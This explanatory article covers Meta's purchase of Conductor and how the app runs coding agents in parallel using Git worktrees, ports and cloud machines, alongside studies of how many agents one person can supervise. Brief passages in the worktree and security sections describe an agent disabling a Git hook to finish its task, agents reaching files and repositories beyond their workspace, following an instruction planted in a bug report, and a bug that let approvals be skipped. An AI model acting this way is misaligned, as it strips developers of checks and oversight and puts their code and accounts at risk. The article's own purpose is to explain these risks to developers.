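# Meta's purchase of Conductor, an app for running AI coding agents in parallel

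## What did Meta buy in November 2026?

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, bought Conductor, a San Francisco startup that makes a Mac app of the same name. The app lets one software developer run several AI coding agents at the same time, each on its own copy of a project. The news site Axios reported the purchase on 4 November 2026, and Charlie Holtz, Conductor's co-founder and chief executive, confirmed it that day on X and on Conductor's website. Meta also confirmed the deal to the technology news site TechCrunch but declined to comment further (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*).

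Holtz and Jackson de Campos founded the company in 2024 and released the app in July 2025. By the time of the sale, the product included a Mac app, an iPhone app and Conductor Cloud, a hosted service that runs agents on remote machines. The iPhone app came out on 2 October 2026, according to Conductor's changelog (Conductor, 2026). The product also had a programming interface that lets other software start agents and send them instructions. Conductor opened an early version of this interface to paying users in July 2026 (Conductor, *Early access multiplayer, API, background tasks, performance*, 2026). None of these parts contains an AI model of Conductor's own.

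### Coding agents, branches and pull requests

A developer who asks a chatbot about a bug gets text back, and then has to paste the suggested code into the right file and test it. A coding agent does these steps too. It is an AI model connected to tools that let it read a project's files, edit them and run commands, such as the one that starts the project's tests. The model chooses an action, receives the result (such as a file's contents or an error message) and uses it to choose the next action. This loop runs until the model reports that the task is finished or sends the developer a question. Conductor's users mainly run two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent can work on a long task for hours, which may leave the developer with little to do and an obvious reason to start a second agent.

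A developer who maintains an online shop might have three bugs to fix: the checkout page rounds sales tax wrongly, the search page crashes on an empty query, and password-reset emails go out in the wrong language. The shop's code is in a repository, which contains the project's files and the history of their changes. A program, usually Git, records this history so that the developer can return to any recorded version of the code or look up who changed a given line and when.

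Suppose she starts three agents in the folder where she normally works. The tax agent runs the tests and they fail because the search agent is halfway through rewriting a file that both bugs involve. The error message doesn't show where the fault came from, so the tax agent may start editing the search code. Even if all three agents finish, their edits are mixed together, and she has no easy way to accept the tax fix without the search fix.

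Git's remedy for the heap is the branch, a separate line of changes in a repository, which a developer can later merge into the main one. She makes three branches from the same starting state, and whatever an agent records on one leaves the other two as they were. An ordinary working folder shows only one branch at a time, though, so agents that work at the same moment need separate folders as well as separate branches. (Conductor creates these with a feature of Git known as worktrees.)

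When the tax agent finishes, she reads the diff, a line-by-line view of what the change adds and removes. For a rounding error, she might expect a couple of altered lines and a new test. If the diff runs to forty files, something has probably gone wrong, and she can delete the branch without affecting anything else. If she is satisfied, she opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch. Colleagues comment on it and automated tests run against it before someone merges or rejects it.

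Branches keep the three pieces of work apart only until she merges them. If the tax fix and the email fix both change the same line of a shared settings file, Git will merge the first and stop at the second until someone chooses which version to keep.

She could do all of this without Conductor by making the branches and folders by hand, opening a terminal window for each agent, and checking each window to see which agent had finished and which was waiting for an answer. An agent manager is software that takes over this bookkeeping. It starts several coding agents, tracks them and helps the developer review their work. The *Introduction* to Conductor's documentation says that each task gets its own workspace, branch, files, terminal, diff and review path. Once the work is ready, the developer can read the diff, open the pull request, merge it and archive the workspace in the same app.

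Some features of such software are small and practical. Since late September, for example, Conductor has blocked users from merging inside the app when the pull request on GitHub, the site where many teams keep their repositories, no longer matches the code in their workspace. A careful developer working on one branch would notice the mismatch, but it is easier to miss with several in progress.

The models still belong to the companies that make them. Conductor's home page invites users to bring their own subscriptions and keys, and lists four agents that the app runs: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The developer with three bugs therefore pays Anthropic or OpenAI for the model's work whether or not she uses Conductor. Conductor provides the software between her and the agents. In *Conductor*, the startup investor Y Combinator's profile of the company, the founders write that they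 are building "the human interface to AI organizations".

Conductor could bring Meta an interface, the code behind it, its users, and the people who had built it. The purchase did not include a new model or, strictly speaking, a coding agent. Meta already had a coding agent, Muse Code, which it had launched in August.

### Where the team went

In a short announcement on the company's site, Holtz wrote that Conductor "is joining Meta" and that the team has "big, crazy plans for the next interface", with something new for people to use early in 2027. He did not describe the product. In the questions and answers below the announcement, the company says it cannot share much yet about what it will build.

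Ten people signed the letter, by first name only, including Charlie and Jackson. If everyone signed, the team Meta took on was about ten people. Neither Holtz nor Meta has given a headcount for the deal, and it is unclear from the letter whether every employee took a job at Meta.

Holtz said on X, though not in that letter, that the team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's AI models and products. Sunil (2026), in *Meta acquires AI coding startup Conductor*, quotes him as looking forward to working there with Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, the division's head of product. Holtz also wrote that the division had "the highest talent density of all the labs", but outsiders can learn very little from a new employee's praise of his employer. The mention of Friedman is more useful because it fits with the promise of a new product, since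 a head of product is a natural partner for a team that makes an interface. Holtz did not say who would report to whom.

Wang had himself joined Meta through a much larger deal. He ran Scale AI, best known for labelling data used to train AI models. In June 2025 Meta paid around $15 billion in cash for 49% of the company, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025).

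The known terms of the Conductor deal come from Holtz, writing under his own name, and from Conductor's own notices, not from anonymous sources. Meta only confirmed the deal. What is known is therefore reliable, but nearly all of it comes from the seller's side. The promise of a new product also comes from Holtz, and Meta has not repeated it in a statement of its own.

Conductor announced on 4 November that it would wind the app down in stages, beginning with the cloud service, but later added a note to the same changelog entry saying that Conductor "isn't shutting down". A plan for early 2027 that Holtz described in November may also change.

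### The price and the form of the deal

Meta did not disclose the price, and neither Holtz's letter nor the changelog in which Conductor told its users about the sale includes a figure. The price may never be published. Meta has to report acquisitions that are material to its finances, but a startup with around ten people could easily be too small to be material for a company of Meta's size. The price might then be reported only as part of a total for several deals.

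The form of the deal is also unknown, and it matters more than it may seem to. "Meta bought Conductor" could describe at least three different transactions:

- Meta buys the shares. The company passes to Meta whole, with its code, contracts, debts and obligations to customers, and the shareholders receive the price.
- Meta buys assets. It picks out what it wants, such as the code, the name and the customer accounts. The old company receives the money, settles what it owes and distributes the rest.
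- Meta mainly hires. The staff sign employment contracts, perhaps alongside a licence to use the software, and the old company may go on existing with few people in it.

Holtz's letter does not make clear which form the deal took. He wrote that Conductor was "joining" Meta and did not use the words "buy" or "acquire", which come from press reports. At the foot of the announcement page, the product appears as "Conductor from Meta" above a 2026 copyright notice in Meta's name. That counts against the third form, at least as a pure hiring deal, since a company that had only hired the staff would have no claim to the website or the brand. It fits a purchase of shares and a purchase of assets equally well.

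Meta's other recent deals don't show what form the Conductor purchase took, because they were structured in different ways. The Scale AI investment was a minority stake without voting rights, and Scale remained a separate company. In March 2026 Meta hired the founders and team of Dreamer, a startup that helped people create their own AI agents. Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026), based on an internal post by Wang, reported that Dreamer's backers would get their money back, though the other terms were secret. The visible outcome, a startup's team moving into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Wang, would have looked the same if Meta had taken over the company.

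Then in May Meta made an ordinary acquisition, of Assured Robot Intelligence, which develops AI models for robots. That team also joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Meta again did not disclose the financial terms. But Bloomberg's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson said the company had closed the acquisition that day. Ownership changes hands at closing, often some time after the two sides sign. Neither side has given a closing date for Conductor.

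Meta often keeps the price of its smaller deals secret, but not always. In December 2025 it agreed to pay more than $2 billion for Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, according to the technology site TechDefused. That figure doesn't indicate what Meta paid for Conductor, because the two companies have little in common except that both work with AI agents.

The undisclosed terms matter most to Conductor's investors and staff. Startup investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything for their shares. Everyone gains if the sale price is high enough, but investors may take most of the proceeds if it is low. Buyers in this industry also tend to offer the people they want a separate package of pay and stock, earned by staying for some years. Any published figure for the deal could therefore combine the price of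 the company with future pay for its team. Holtz and Meta have not disclosed either amount or how long anyone from Conductor has agreed to stay.

The legal form matters less to users, and mostly because of their data. In the announcement, Conductor told them that it had never sold their data or trained models on it, and that it still would not. If Meta bought shares, that promise would stay with the same legal company under a new owner. If Meta bought assets, a different company might hold the data, and users would want to know whether it had also taken on the promise. Conductor referred them to its privacy policy but did not explain how the sale affected the promise.

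## How does Conductor run several coding agents on one codebase?

An agent that reads a file, works for a minute and then writes the file back can overwrite changes another agent saved in the meantime. Git can't restore the lost lines if they weren't committed (recorded in the project's history), and an agent halfway through a task has often committed nothing.

Conductor's founders first cloned their repository into three folders and ran Claude Code in each, which they likened on Y Combinator's site to "driving a Subaru with a jet engine strapped on". Separate clones keep agents from overwriting each other, but each clone is a complete repository with its own history, so a commit in one doesn't exist in the others until somebody uploads it to a shared server and downloads it again. Conductor is built around worktrees, a lighter tool for this that Git has had since 2015.

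### What a worktree separates and what it shares

A git worktree is an extra working folder attached to a repository that already exists. The developer who maintains the online shop could create one for the tax bug by typing:

```
git worktree add ../shop-tax -b fix-tax
```

Git makes a folder called `shop-tax`, fills it with the project's files and checks out a new branch, `fix-tax`, inside it. A small file in the folder points back to the original repository, so Git doesn't need to copy the history, and the step is quick even for a project with years of commits.

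According to Conductor's *Git worktrees*, all the worktrees of a repository share its history, branch names and remotes (the addresses of copies on servers such as GitHub's). Each has its own files on disk and its own checked-out branch, so an agent can rewrite `checkout.js` in its folder without changing the copies in other folders. Once the agent commits its changes, they enter the shared history, and the developer can inspect or merge them from any folder without downloading anything.

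Git lets a branch be checked out in only one worktree at a time. If two worktrees shared a branch, a commit in one would move the branch forward, and the files in the other would no longer match it. A Conductor workspace therefore normally corresponds to one branch. Conductor's *Isolated workspaces* advises developers who want the same code in two workspaces to create a second branch from the first.

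A drawback of the shared repository is that all worktrees use the same Git settings and hooks by default. Hooks are scripts that Git runs automatically, for instance before each commit. If an agent disables a hook to finish its own task, the hook is disabled for the other workspaces too.

Conductor adds the agent's chats, a terminal, a list of changes and the pull request's status to the bare worktree. It usually puts the folder under `~/conductor/workspaces` and names it after a city. According to Conductor's *FAQ*, this lets agents and other programs find the files in the same place even if the branch name changes. Claude Code can also create worktrees with its `--worktree` option, but it leaves more of the setup, review and cleanup to the user.

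### One task from start to finish

The shop's developer first adds her repository. She can choose a folder on her Mac, pick a GitHub project or have Conductor create a new repository. The app uses the GitHub login from her terminal, so if that works she doesn't need to connect anything else, according to Conductor's *Your first workspace*.

Next she creates a workspace for the tax bug. She can start it from an existing branch, an open pull request, or an issue (a bug report or request) in GitHub or the task tracker Linear. Conductor creates the branch and the worktree, and when she starts the first chat, it instructs the agent to name the branch to fit the work.

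At this point the shop probably won't run, because Git fills a new worktree only with the files it tracks, and most projects set it to ignore some files. The shop's `.env.local`, for example, might contain a database password and a test key for the payment service, which nobody should publish with the code. The file is in the developer's usual folder but missing from the new one. In Conductor's "Files to copy" setting, she can list the ignored files that every workspace needs. The app copies a listed file only if Git already ignores it.

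Copying isn't always enough. The shop's libraries, for instance, usually need to be installed again. A setup script handles tasks like this each time Conductor creates a workspace. The sample script in Conductor's *Configure your project* is a single line, `pnpm install`, which downloads a JavaScript project's libraries. Real scripts may also generate files or prepare a local database. The developer can ask an agent to write the script. Conductor supplies a prompt for this, with instructions to inspect the project, avoid destructive commands and save the script in Conductor's own settings so that the repository doesn't change.

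Now she writes her prompt. She might say that sales tax at checkout is sometimes a cent too low, and ask the agent to find the cause, fix it and add a test. She can attach files, screenshots or logs. Conductor also sends the agent instructions explaining that it is running inside Conductor and what a workspace is. It sends more instructions when she clicks certain buttons, such as the one that creates a pull request, and she can read and change the instructions for those buttons in the settings.

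When the agent reports that it has finished, she starts the shop with the Run button. The button runs a command she has saved, using the workspace's folder, so the page in her browser comes from the agent's code and not from her usual copy. Conductor's *Workflow* recommends taking this quick look first, where possible, and reading the code afterwards. This order is sensible because studying the diff is of little use if the checkout page doesn't load.

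The diff viewer lets her comment on a line and send the comment back to the agent that made the change. She can also have an agent review the changes before she reviews them herself. Once she is satisfied, she opens a pull request, and Conductor can draft its description. One tab shows automated test results, colleagues' comments and any unfinished to-do items. If these are all in order, she merges the pull request.

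Archiving then removes the workspace from the sidebar, and she can restore it later with its chat history. Since April, archiving has also saved uncommitted edits as a commit, according to Conductor's release notes in *Per-repo Spotlight, HTML previews* (2026), so a developer who archives a failed experiment should still be able to find the code later.

### Three tasks in three workspaces

The search bug and the email bug each get a workspace of their own, because the developer could ship either fix without waiting for the others. The result might look like this, with invented city names and port numbers:

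| Workspace | Task | Branch | Ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| lisbon | Sales tax rounds wrongly | `fix-tax` | 55100–55109 |
| nairobi | Search crashes on an empty query | `fix-search` | 55110–55119 |
| osaka | Reset emails use the wrong language | `fix-email` | 55120–55129 |

A port is a number that identifies which program on a computer should receive a connection. Two programs can't normally listen on the same port. Suppose the shop's test server always uses port 3000. If the tax agent has already started the server, the search agent will get an error when it tries to start its own copy. Worse, the search agent might ignore the error, open port 3000 to check its fix, and test the tax agent's version of the shop instead of its own.

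Conductor avoids this by giving each local workspace ten ports. The first number is in a variable called `CONDUCTOR_PORT`, and the last is that number plus nine, according to Conductor's instructions for agents. The saved command for the Run button becomes:

```
pnpm dev --port $CONDUCTOR_PORT
```

This line is the same in every workspace, but it starts the shop on port 55100 in Lisbon, 55110 in Nairobi and 55120 in Osaka, so the developer can open all three in separate browser tabs. The other ports in each workspace are for whatever else the project runs. In Osaka she might use 55121 for a program that catches outgoing emails, so that she can check their language without sending any.

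Some projects can't run from a workspace folder, or can't run twice on one computer. Conductor's Spotlight testing feature is for these projects. It runs a single copy of the project and swaps branches in and out of it. The agents can still write code at the same time, but the developer has to test their branches one at a time.

A computer may run out of memory before it runs out of ports, since three running copies of a project need roughly three times as much memory as one. In *Flight*, a developer who had used Conductor for some months writes that running more than one copy of a project's software slowed down everything else on the computer. That project had several parts that had to run together, and a small website would be less demanding.

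Suppose the search agent finishes first. The developer tries an empty query on port 55110, reads a short diff and merges the branch. The merge doesn't change the Lisbon and Osaka folders, which still contain the shop's code as it was when she created them, plus their own agents' edits. The other two agents are now working on slightly outdated copies, which fall further behind the main branch with every merge.

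### Two branches that change the same function

If the three fixes change different lines, their branches will probably merge without trouble. Now suppose that the developer adds a fourth workspace, for discount codes, while the tax agent is still working. Both tasks involve the function that calculates what a customer pays, in cents:

```
function orderTotal(prices, taxRate) {
  const subtotal = sum(prices);
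  return subtotal + Math.floor(subtotal * taxRate);
}
```

The tax bug is in the last calculation. `Math.floor` drops any fraction of a cent, so 8% tax on an item at $19.99 comes to 159 cents when it should be 160. The tax agent replaces `Math.floor` with `Math.round`. The discount agent, working in the other folder, still has the old line and changes it to subtract a discount. The agents don't interfere with each other, and both sets of tests pass.

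The developer merges the tax fix. When she turns to the discount branch, GitHub reports a conflict. She, or the agent, then merges the updated main branch into the discount branch, and Git writes both versions of the line into the file:

```
<<<<<<< HEAD
  return subtotal - discount + Math.floor(subtotal * taxRate);
=======
  return subtotal + Math.round(subtotal * taxRate);
>>>>>>> main
```

Neither version is right. With a $5 discount on the $19.99 item, the upper line charges $16.58 and brings back the rounding bug, while the lower line charges $21.59 because it leaves out the discount. Combining the two edits gives $16.59, which is correct only if the shop owes tax on the full price. If it owes tax on the discounted price, the total should be $16.19. The tax task had no discount, so the question of which price to tax didn't come up there, and the discount agent may never have considered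 it.

When two agents share a folder, the second might notice the first one's edit and account for it, or might overwrite it. Separate worktrees prevent overwriting, but they also delay anyone noticing that the two tasks overlap. Course slides from UT Austin on parallel agents list "separate worktrees eliminate coordination conflicts" as a common misunderstanding.

Git reports this conflict, but it can miss others because it compares lines of text without interpreting what they mean. Suppose the tax agent also changes `orderTotal` to take the rate as 8 instead of 0.08, and updates every call to the function in its folder. The discount agent adds a page that previews the discounted price and calls the function with 0.08. The tax agent can't correct that call because the new page isn't in its folder. If the two branches touch different lines, Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and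 the preview shows about one cent of tax on a $15 order. To catch the error, someone needs to test the new page after the merge or remember both changes.

Conductor suggests asking an agent to help resolve conflicts, then running the tests again and rereading the diff. The testing and rereading matter more, because an agent told only to remove the conflict may well pick one of the two lines above. Preventing the overlap is easier. Conductor's *Run parallel Claude Codes with worktrees and a UI* tells users to avoid giving two agents the same broad refactor, a reorganisation of code that touches many files, and to finish with one workspace at a time. To follow this advice, a developer has to know roughly which files each task will affect before assigning it, which is often impossible for a bug that nobody has diagnosed yet.

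### When agents should share a workspace

Since October 2025, a workspace has been able to hold several chats, each with its own agent. These agents share a branch and files, which worktrees are meant to prevent. Sharing is useful when agents need to see each other's unfinished work.

Agents most clearly need to share a workspace when one reviews another's work. If one agent has changed the tax calculation, the agent reviewing it needs the actual diff, including uncommitted changes. In a separate workspace, it would get the old code. Conductor's *Parallel agents* gives similar examples: an agent that repairs tests after another has changed the code, or changes to the shop's web page and server that must be released together. The discount and tax tasks could arguably have shared a workspace too, but both changes would then have been in a single pull request.

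According to the same page, agents in one workspace can edit the same files. An agent that only reads files, such as a reviewer, can safely run alongside another, but two agents that edit files are safest run one at a time. Conductor doesn't appear to enforce this, so the developer has to manage it.

Conductor's guidance is less clear about comparing two solutions to one problem. It lists comparing approaches among the uses of a shared workspace, but recommends separate workspaces for exploratory work if the branches may diverge. The two pieces of advice can be compatible, since agents can discuss rival plans in one workspace without interfering with each other but need separate files once each starts building its own plan.

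### What a local agent can still reach

A worktree prevents accidents between agents that stay in their folders, but it doesn't stop them from leaving. According to Conductor, agents on the user's Mac run with all the permissions of the user's account and without a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can touch). The agent in the Lisbon workspace can open the files in the Osaka workspace, the developer's original folder, her other projects and most of her documents. Conductor's documentation says in several places that workspace isolation is for development and is not a security boundary.

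By default, Conductor uses the logins for Claude Code and other agents already saved on the user's machine. This saves the user some setup, but an agent can also use whatever else she is logged in to. If she can upload code to her employer's repositories from her terminal, an agent in any workspace can too, even if she opened that workspace for a different project. The agent might do so because it misread the task or followed an instruction someone had planted in a bug report.

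Users can set some controls on agents. Conductor's *Security and permissions* describes approvals, which make an agent wait for the user's consent before certain steps, such as running a command or fetching a web page. But someone with four agents waiting may start to approve requests without reading them, which makes approvals less useful. In May 2026 Conductor also fixed a bug that could let Claude Code skip approvals. macOS adds its own prompts when a program tries to open protected folders such as Downloads. These prompts name Conductor because it launched the agent. Conductor advises users to approve only what the task needs.

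Conductor says in its FAQ that most users have no problems running agents unsandboxed, but it offers no figures on how often anything goes wrong. It suggests a separate computer or a virtual machine for users who want to be extra safe.

Even with separate folders and ports, agents can interfere with each other through a shared database. Suppose the shop's `.env.local` contains the address of a test database on the developer's Mac. When Conductor copies the file into three workspaces, all three agents get the same address. The tax agent deletes old data to set up a clean test, and the search agent's tests fail because the products they need are gone.

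Projects have to solve this for themselves. Kolibri's *Multi-Agent / Multi-Worktree Setup*, a guide for contributors to the education software, warns that agents will lock each other out of the database if they all use the default data folder. Each agent has to set its own data folder and pick its own ports for two servers. The shop's developer could similarly have her setup script create a new database for each workspace and write its address into the copied file.

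### Conductor Cloud

Agents in a local workspace stop when the Mac sleeps or shuts down. Conductor has a setting that keeps the computer awake while agents are running, but it turns off when the battery falls below 10%. The user also has to keep the app open. Agents in Conductor Cloud keep running when the Mac is asleep or the app is closed.

Each cloud workspace is a virtual machine for one repository and one branch. The machines run Linux in data centres in the eastern United States and belong to Vercel, a hosting company that worked closely with Conductor on the service. According to Conductor's *Cloud FAQ*, each machine has eight virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 32 GB of temporary storage. Four agents get four machines, so a developer whose laptop struggles with a second copy of the project doesn't have to fit every copy into the laptop's memory. The agents keep working after the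 laptop closes, until the remote machine goes to sleep.

A team sets up its environment once, as a template that Conductor calls the Cloud Computer. The template contains the team's repositories, installed software, settings and secrets. Every new workspace starts from the latest version that built successfully. According to Conductor, existing workspaces keep the version they started with. Diffs, chats and pull requests work as they do locally, but the cloud service supports only GitHub repositories.

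Running each agent on its own cloud machine separates it from other agents and from the user's computer far better than a worktree does. A cloud agent can't read documents on the user's laptop unless the user gives it permission to act there. It can still use any secret the team has put in the template. If those secrets include the password to a shared database, agents on separate machines can interfere with each other there just as they would on one Mac.

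Cloud users also give up some privacy. When Conductor runs locally, messages go straight from the user's Mac to the model's provider, and the session record stays on the Mac. Conductor stores cloud chats on its own servers because it needs them to keep the workspace running and to show it to colleagues.

Sharing work is a major purpose of the service. A colleague can open the same workspace from a link, read the conversation, add instructions or take over the task. In *Multiplayer Coding Agents in the Cloud*, a Mastra podcast episode, Holtz predicts that ambitious projects will need several people and several agents working together. Since October, Conductor has labelled each message with its sender so that an agent can identify who gave each instruction when several people share a chat.

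A team could use the programming interface to write a bot for its chat system that takes a bug report, creates a workspace, passes the report to an agent and posts the agent's reply. Conductor says that agents in cloud workspaces have also been able to use the interface since July, so one agent can create more workspaces and direct the agents in them.

The iPhone app, which lets users chat with agents and merge pull requests, at first worked only with cloud workspaces. Later in October, Conductor added an experimental way to control local workspaces from the phone. After scanning a code on the Mac to pair the devices, users can start workspaces, send messages and stop agents remotely. The agents still run on the Mac, which has to stay on. Conductor keeps it awake while the phone is connected, as long as the Mac is plugged in.

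Conductor Cloud had its general launch on 30 July 2026, when Conductor (2026) opened it to anyone who signed up for its Pro plan. Accounts of when it began differ because the company had tested it in public for months. Release notes mention a fix for "remote agents" in April and a "Cloud beta" in May, and on 23 July Conductor gave paying users an early version of a rebuilt service designed around teams. In mid-October the company removed the workspaces left over from the beta.

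### Which agents Conductor runs, and who pays for them

The app began with Claude Code alone. Conductor's *Overview* now lists six coding agents, two more than the company's home page. The dates in this table come mostly from Conductor's *Changelog* (2026):

| Agent | In Conductor since | How the user pays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | July 2025 | Claude subscription or Anthropic API key |
| Codex | 31 October 2025 | ChatGPT plan or OpenAI API key |
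| Cursor | 8 June 2026 | Cursor plan or usage charges |
| OpenCode | 23 June 2026 | The model provider that the user chooses |
| Muse Code | Later in 2026 | Muse Code subscription or Meta API key |
| Antigravity | Later in 2026 | Google AI plan or Gemini API key |

Conductor accepts either a subscription or an API key for most of the agents. A subscription has a fixed monthly price and a limit on use. An API key is a code that identifies the customer to the model's provider, which usually charges for each request. OpenCode is the most flexible of the six agents because it can use models from many providers, including a model that runs on the user's own computer and costs nothing per request.

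Each chat uses one agent and one model, but chats in the same workspace can use different ones. The shop's developer can have Claude Code fix the tax bug and ask Codex to review the diff in the next tab. To do this, she needs accounts with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Since late September, in a partnership with OpenAI, Conductor has let users connect a ChatGPT plan by signing in from the app's settings.

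The local version of Conductor is free. The cloud service requires a paid plan, which covers the workspaces but not the agents' models. At launch, Conductor charged nothing extra for the remote machines but planned to charge for them based on usage later.

The cost of using the models depends on how much text they read and write, which providers measure in tokens, or short pieces of words. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that running several sessions at once multiplies token use. Three agents fixing three bugs in parallel won't necessarily use more tokens than one agent fixing them in turn, since the work is much the same, but they will use them faster. If a developer's subscription has a limit that resets every few hours, all three agents may stop halfway through their tasks, whereas a single agent would have finished the first bug and perhaps the second.

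## How many agents can one developer usefully run?

In a video interview in spring 2026, Charlie Holtz told Aaron Epstein, a partner at Y Combinator, that he could "only really manage like three to five agents at once". According to *Conductor Moves AI Coding Agents to the Cloud*, an article from May, he thought Conductor had already proved that running more than one agent is productive, and he called getting past five "an interface challenge". Holtz sells an interface for running agents, so he has a reason to see the problem that way. But his number is modest for someone in that business and close to what other heavy users report.

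Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research arm who regularly ran several coding sessions in parallel (*ParallelPilot*, 2026). Most ran two to four sessions, and eight usually ran three. The one outlier sent small, isolated bugs to 20 sessions in the cloud. They mostly started a second session because they were tired of waiting for the first. The researchers sought experienced users, and half of the 14 were PhD interns, so a typical developer may well run fewer.

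### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose an agent works alone for t minutes and then needs r minutes from the online shop's developer, who reads the diff, tries the page and writes the next prompt. Each round lasts t + r minutes, and the agent occupies her for r of them. The number of agents she can keep busy is therefore:

```
agents = (t + r) / r = 1 + t/r
```

If t is 45 and r is 15, she can run four agents. She spends 15 minutes on each in turn, and when she finishes with the fourth, the first is ready for her again. These times and those in the table below are illustrative, not measured.

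The formula comes from research on robots. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) measures a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", roughly how long a person can leave it alone. It also proposes "fan-out", the number of robots one person can operate at once. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) gives an equation relating this number to how long a robot stays active and how long a person spends interacting with it. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same idea to find the largest team of robots that one person could manage.

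| Agent works alone (t) | Developer's attention (r) | Agents she can keep busy | Tasks she can review per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 min | 15 min | 4 | 4 |
| 180 min | 15 min | 13 | 4 |
| 45 min | 5 min | 10 | 12 |
| 180 min | 60 min | 4 | 1 |

The number of tasks reviewed per hour, in the last column, matters more than the number of agents. When agents can work alone for three hours instead of 45 minutes, the developer can run 13 of them, but she still reviews only four tasks an hour. She gains only if the longer tasks are also bigger or harder. Bigger tasks tend to produce bigger diffs, and if review time grows in proportion, as in the bottom row, she is back to four agents. Faster review increases both the number of agents she can run and the number of tasks she can review per hour.

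In the model, if she opens more workspaces and runs eight agents with the original times, each one works for 45 minutes, waits an hour for her attention and then gets 15 minutes of it. She still finishes four tasks an hour. Unlike a neglected robot, which may hit a wall, a coding agent that has finished can wait overnight without doing any damage, but its branch falls further behind the main one.

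Holtz has since become more optimistic. On the Mastra podcast, he said that newer models run longer and need less prodding, so people can run many more agents at once. Both changes raise the number of agents in the formula. He also said that his team looks at the code less and less, which raises the number too but is riskier. The formula gives the same result whether a review takes five minutes because the developer has good tools or because she skipped most of the diff.

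In a talk that June, *Orchestras, not Factories*, Holtz (2026) had described a more careful arrangement. Conductor's engineers mark some parts of their code as "slop-free zones", where a person has to review every change strictly, and are much looser about the rest. One zone is the file of migrations, the scripts that change a database's structure. Holtz said the company had needed to rewrite its whole app a couple of times because it hadn't been careful enough about these zones. For the shop, the tax calculation would be an obvious candidate, unlike the colour of a button.

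### Interruptions and switching

Four agents is closer to a maximum than an average, because agents rarely work for exactly 45 minutes. If two finish at the same time, one has to wait for the developer, and the developer has to wait if none has finished.

Agents also stop to ask questions. Martinelli (2026), in *Five Agents, Fifty Decisions*, quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill's warning that someone with five parallel agents is juggling closer to 50 tasks than five. Suppose the tax agent stops twice during its 45 minutes, each time with a question that takes three minutes to answer, and the developer needs five minutes to remember where she was each of the three times she returns to the task. The task now takes 36 minutes of her attention: 15 for the review, six for the questions and 15 for remembering. The formula now gives 2.25 agents instead of four.

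All 14 people whom Long and colleagues interviewed described some overhead from coordinating and monitoring their sessions. One returned to a window and couldn't remember what they had asked the agent there to do. Others found that an agent had been idle, waiting for an answer to a question.

Martinelli's solution is to make most of the decisions before the agent starts, in a written specification. Someone still has to write the document, but one 20-minute block at the start is easier to manage than ten interruptions, and some of the writing can be reused for later tasks. Nine of the 14 interviewees had made reusable instructions of this kind.

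In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common versions of the simple formula and found that both overestimate how many robots a person can handle. Their own version separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator believes it can. The same gap could easily exist with coding agents. If the shop's developer doesn't trust the tax agent and checks on it every ten minutes, it makes little difference that the agent could have worked alone for 45.

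### Does a better interface raise the limit?

Long and colleagues tested a claim close to Holtz's. They built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs alongside a developer's usual programs, works out which tasks can safely run together, keeps a log of each session and flags agents that need an answer. Sixteen Microsoft employees each worked on two small software projects, one with the tool and one without, in varied order. Each project had six tickets (short written tasks) and a 20-minute limit.

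| Average per participant | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The rate of finished tickets rose by 63%, a large effect that probably isn't due to chance. But participants could run several agents in both halves of the test, so it didn't compare using several agents with using one. They also watched a short video about supervising agents before they used the tool, and some of the improvement may have come from that advice. Most importantly, nobody had to review code, handle pull requests or merge anything. Finishing a ticket every two or three minutes is only possible if r is tiny.

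Fifteen of the 16 participants called themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at parallel work. With the tool, they ran about three agents at once, as many as the experienced interviewees already ran without it. The test therefore supports the idea that an interface can help people reach Holtz's range, but it offers little evidence on whether one could take them beyond it.

Participants' sense of control did not improve significantly, nor did their sense of whether their corrections to the agents had worked. A sample of 16 could miss a modest improvement. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a dashboard helps the developer find out faster which agent needs help, but she still has to judge that agent's work herself.

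### Enough separate work to go round

The number of useful agents also depends on how many independent tasks the project has. If the shop has only three bugs that don't touch the same code, a fourth agent has to work on something that overlaps, even if the developer has attention to spare. Workspaces stop the agents from overwriting each other's work, but she still has to reconcile the overlapping changes when she merges them.

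Of the 16 people in the ParallelPilot test, 14 said beforehand that they had experienced overlapping or conflicting edits. This shows that the problem is common among people who run parallel agents, but not how often it happens to them. The test couldn't measure that because it left out merging. Of the 14 interviewees, 11 divided their code and tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One ignored the boundaries and resolved the conflicts afterwards. Another had found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after the other would have.

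Merging work in the wrong order causes trouble too. Richard, a developer who ran three agents in Conductor, created their workspaces before he had merged the groundwork that all three tasks depended on. The agents had almost nothing to build on, so he had to merge it and recreate the workspaces. A planning tool might have caught this dependency. Long and colleagues cite a study in which tools that were better at finding such dependencies finished about twice as fast and improved the pass rate by 14%.

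### How much review do agents need?

Developers who use agents seem to find them both helpful and tiring. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 83% said that agents reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents were in both groups. Both answers can be true because an agent can save a developer three hours of typing but leave her with an hour of harder work.

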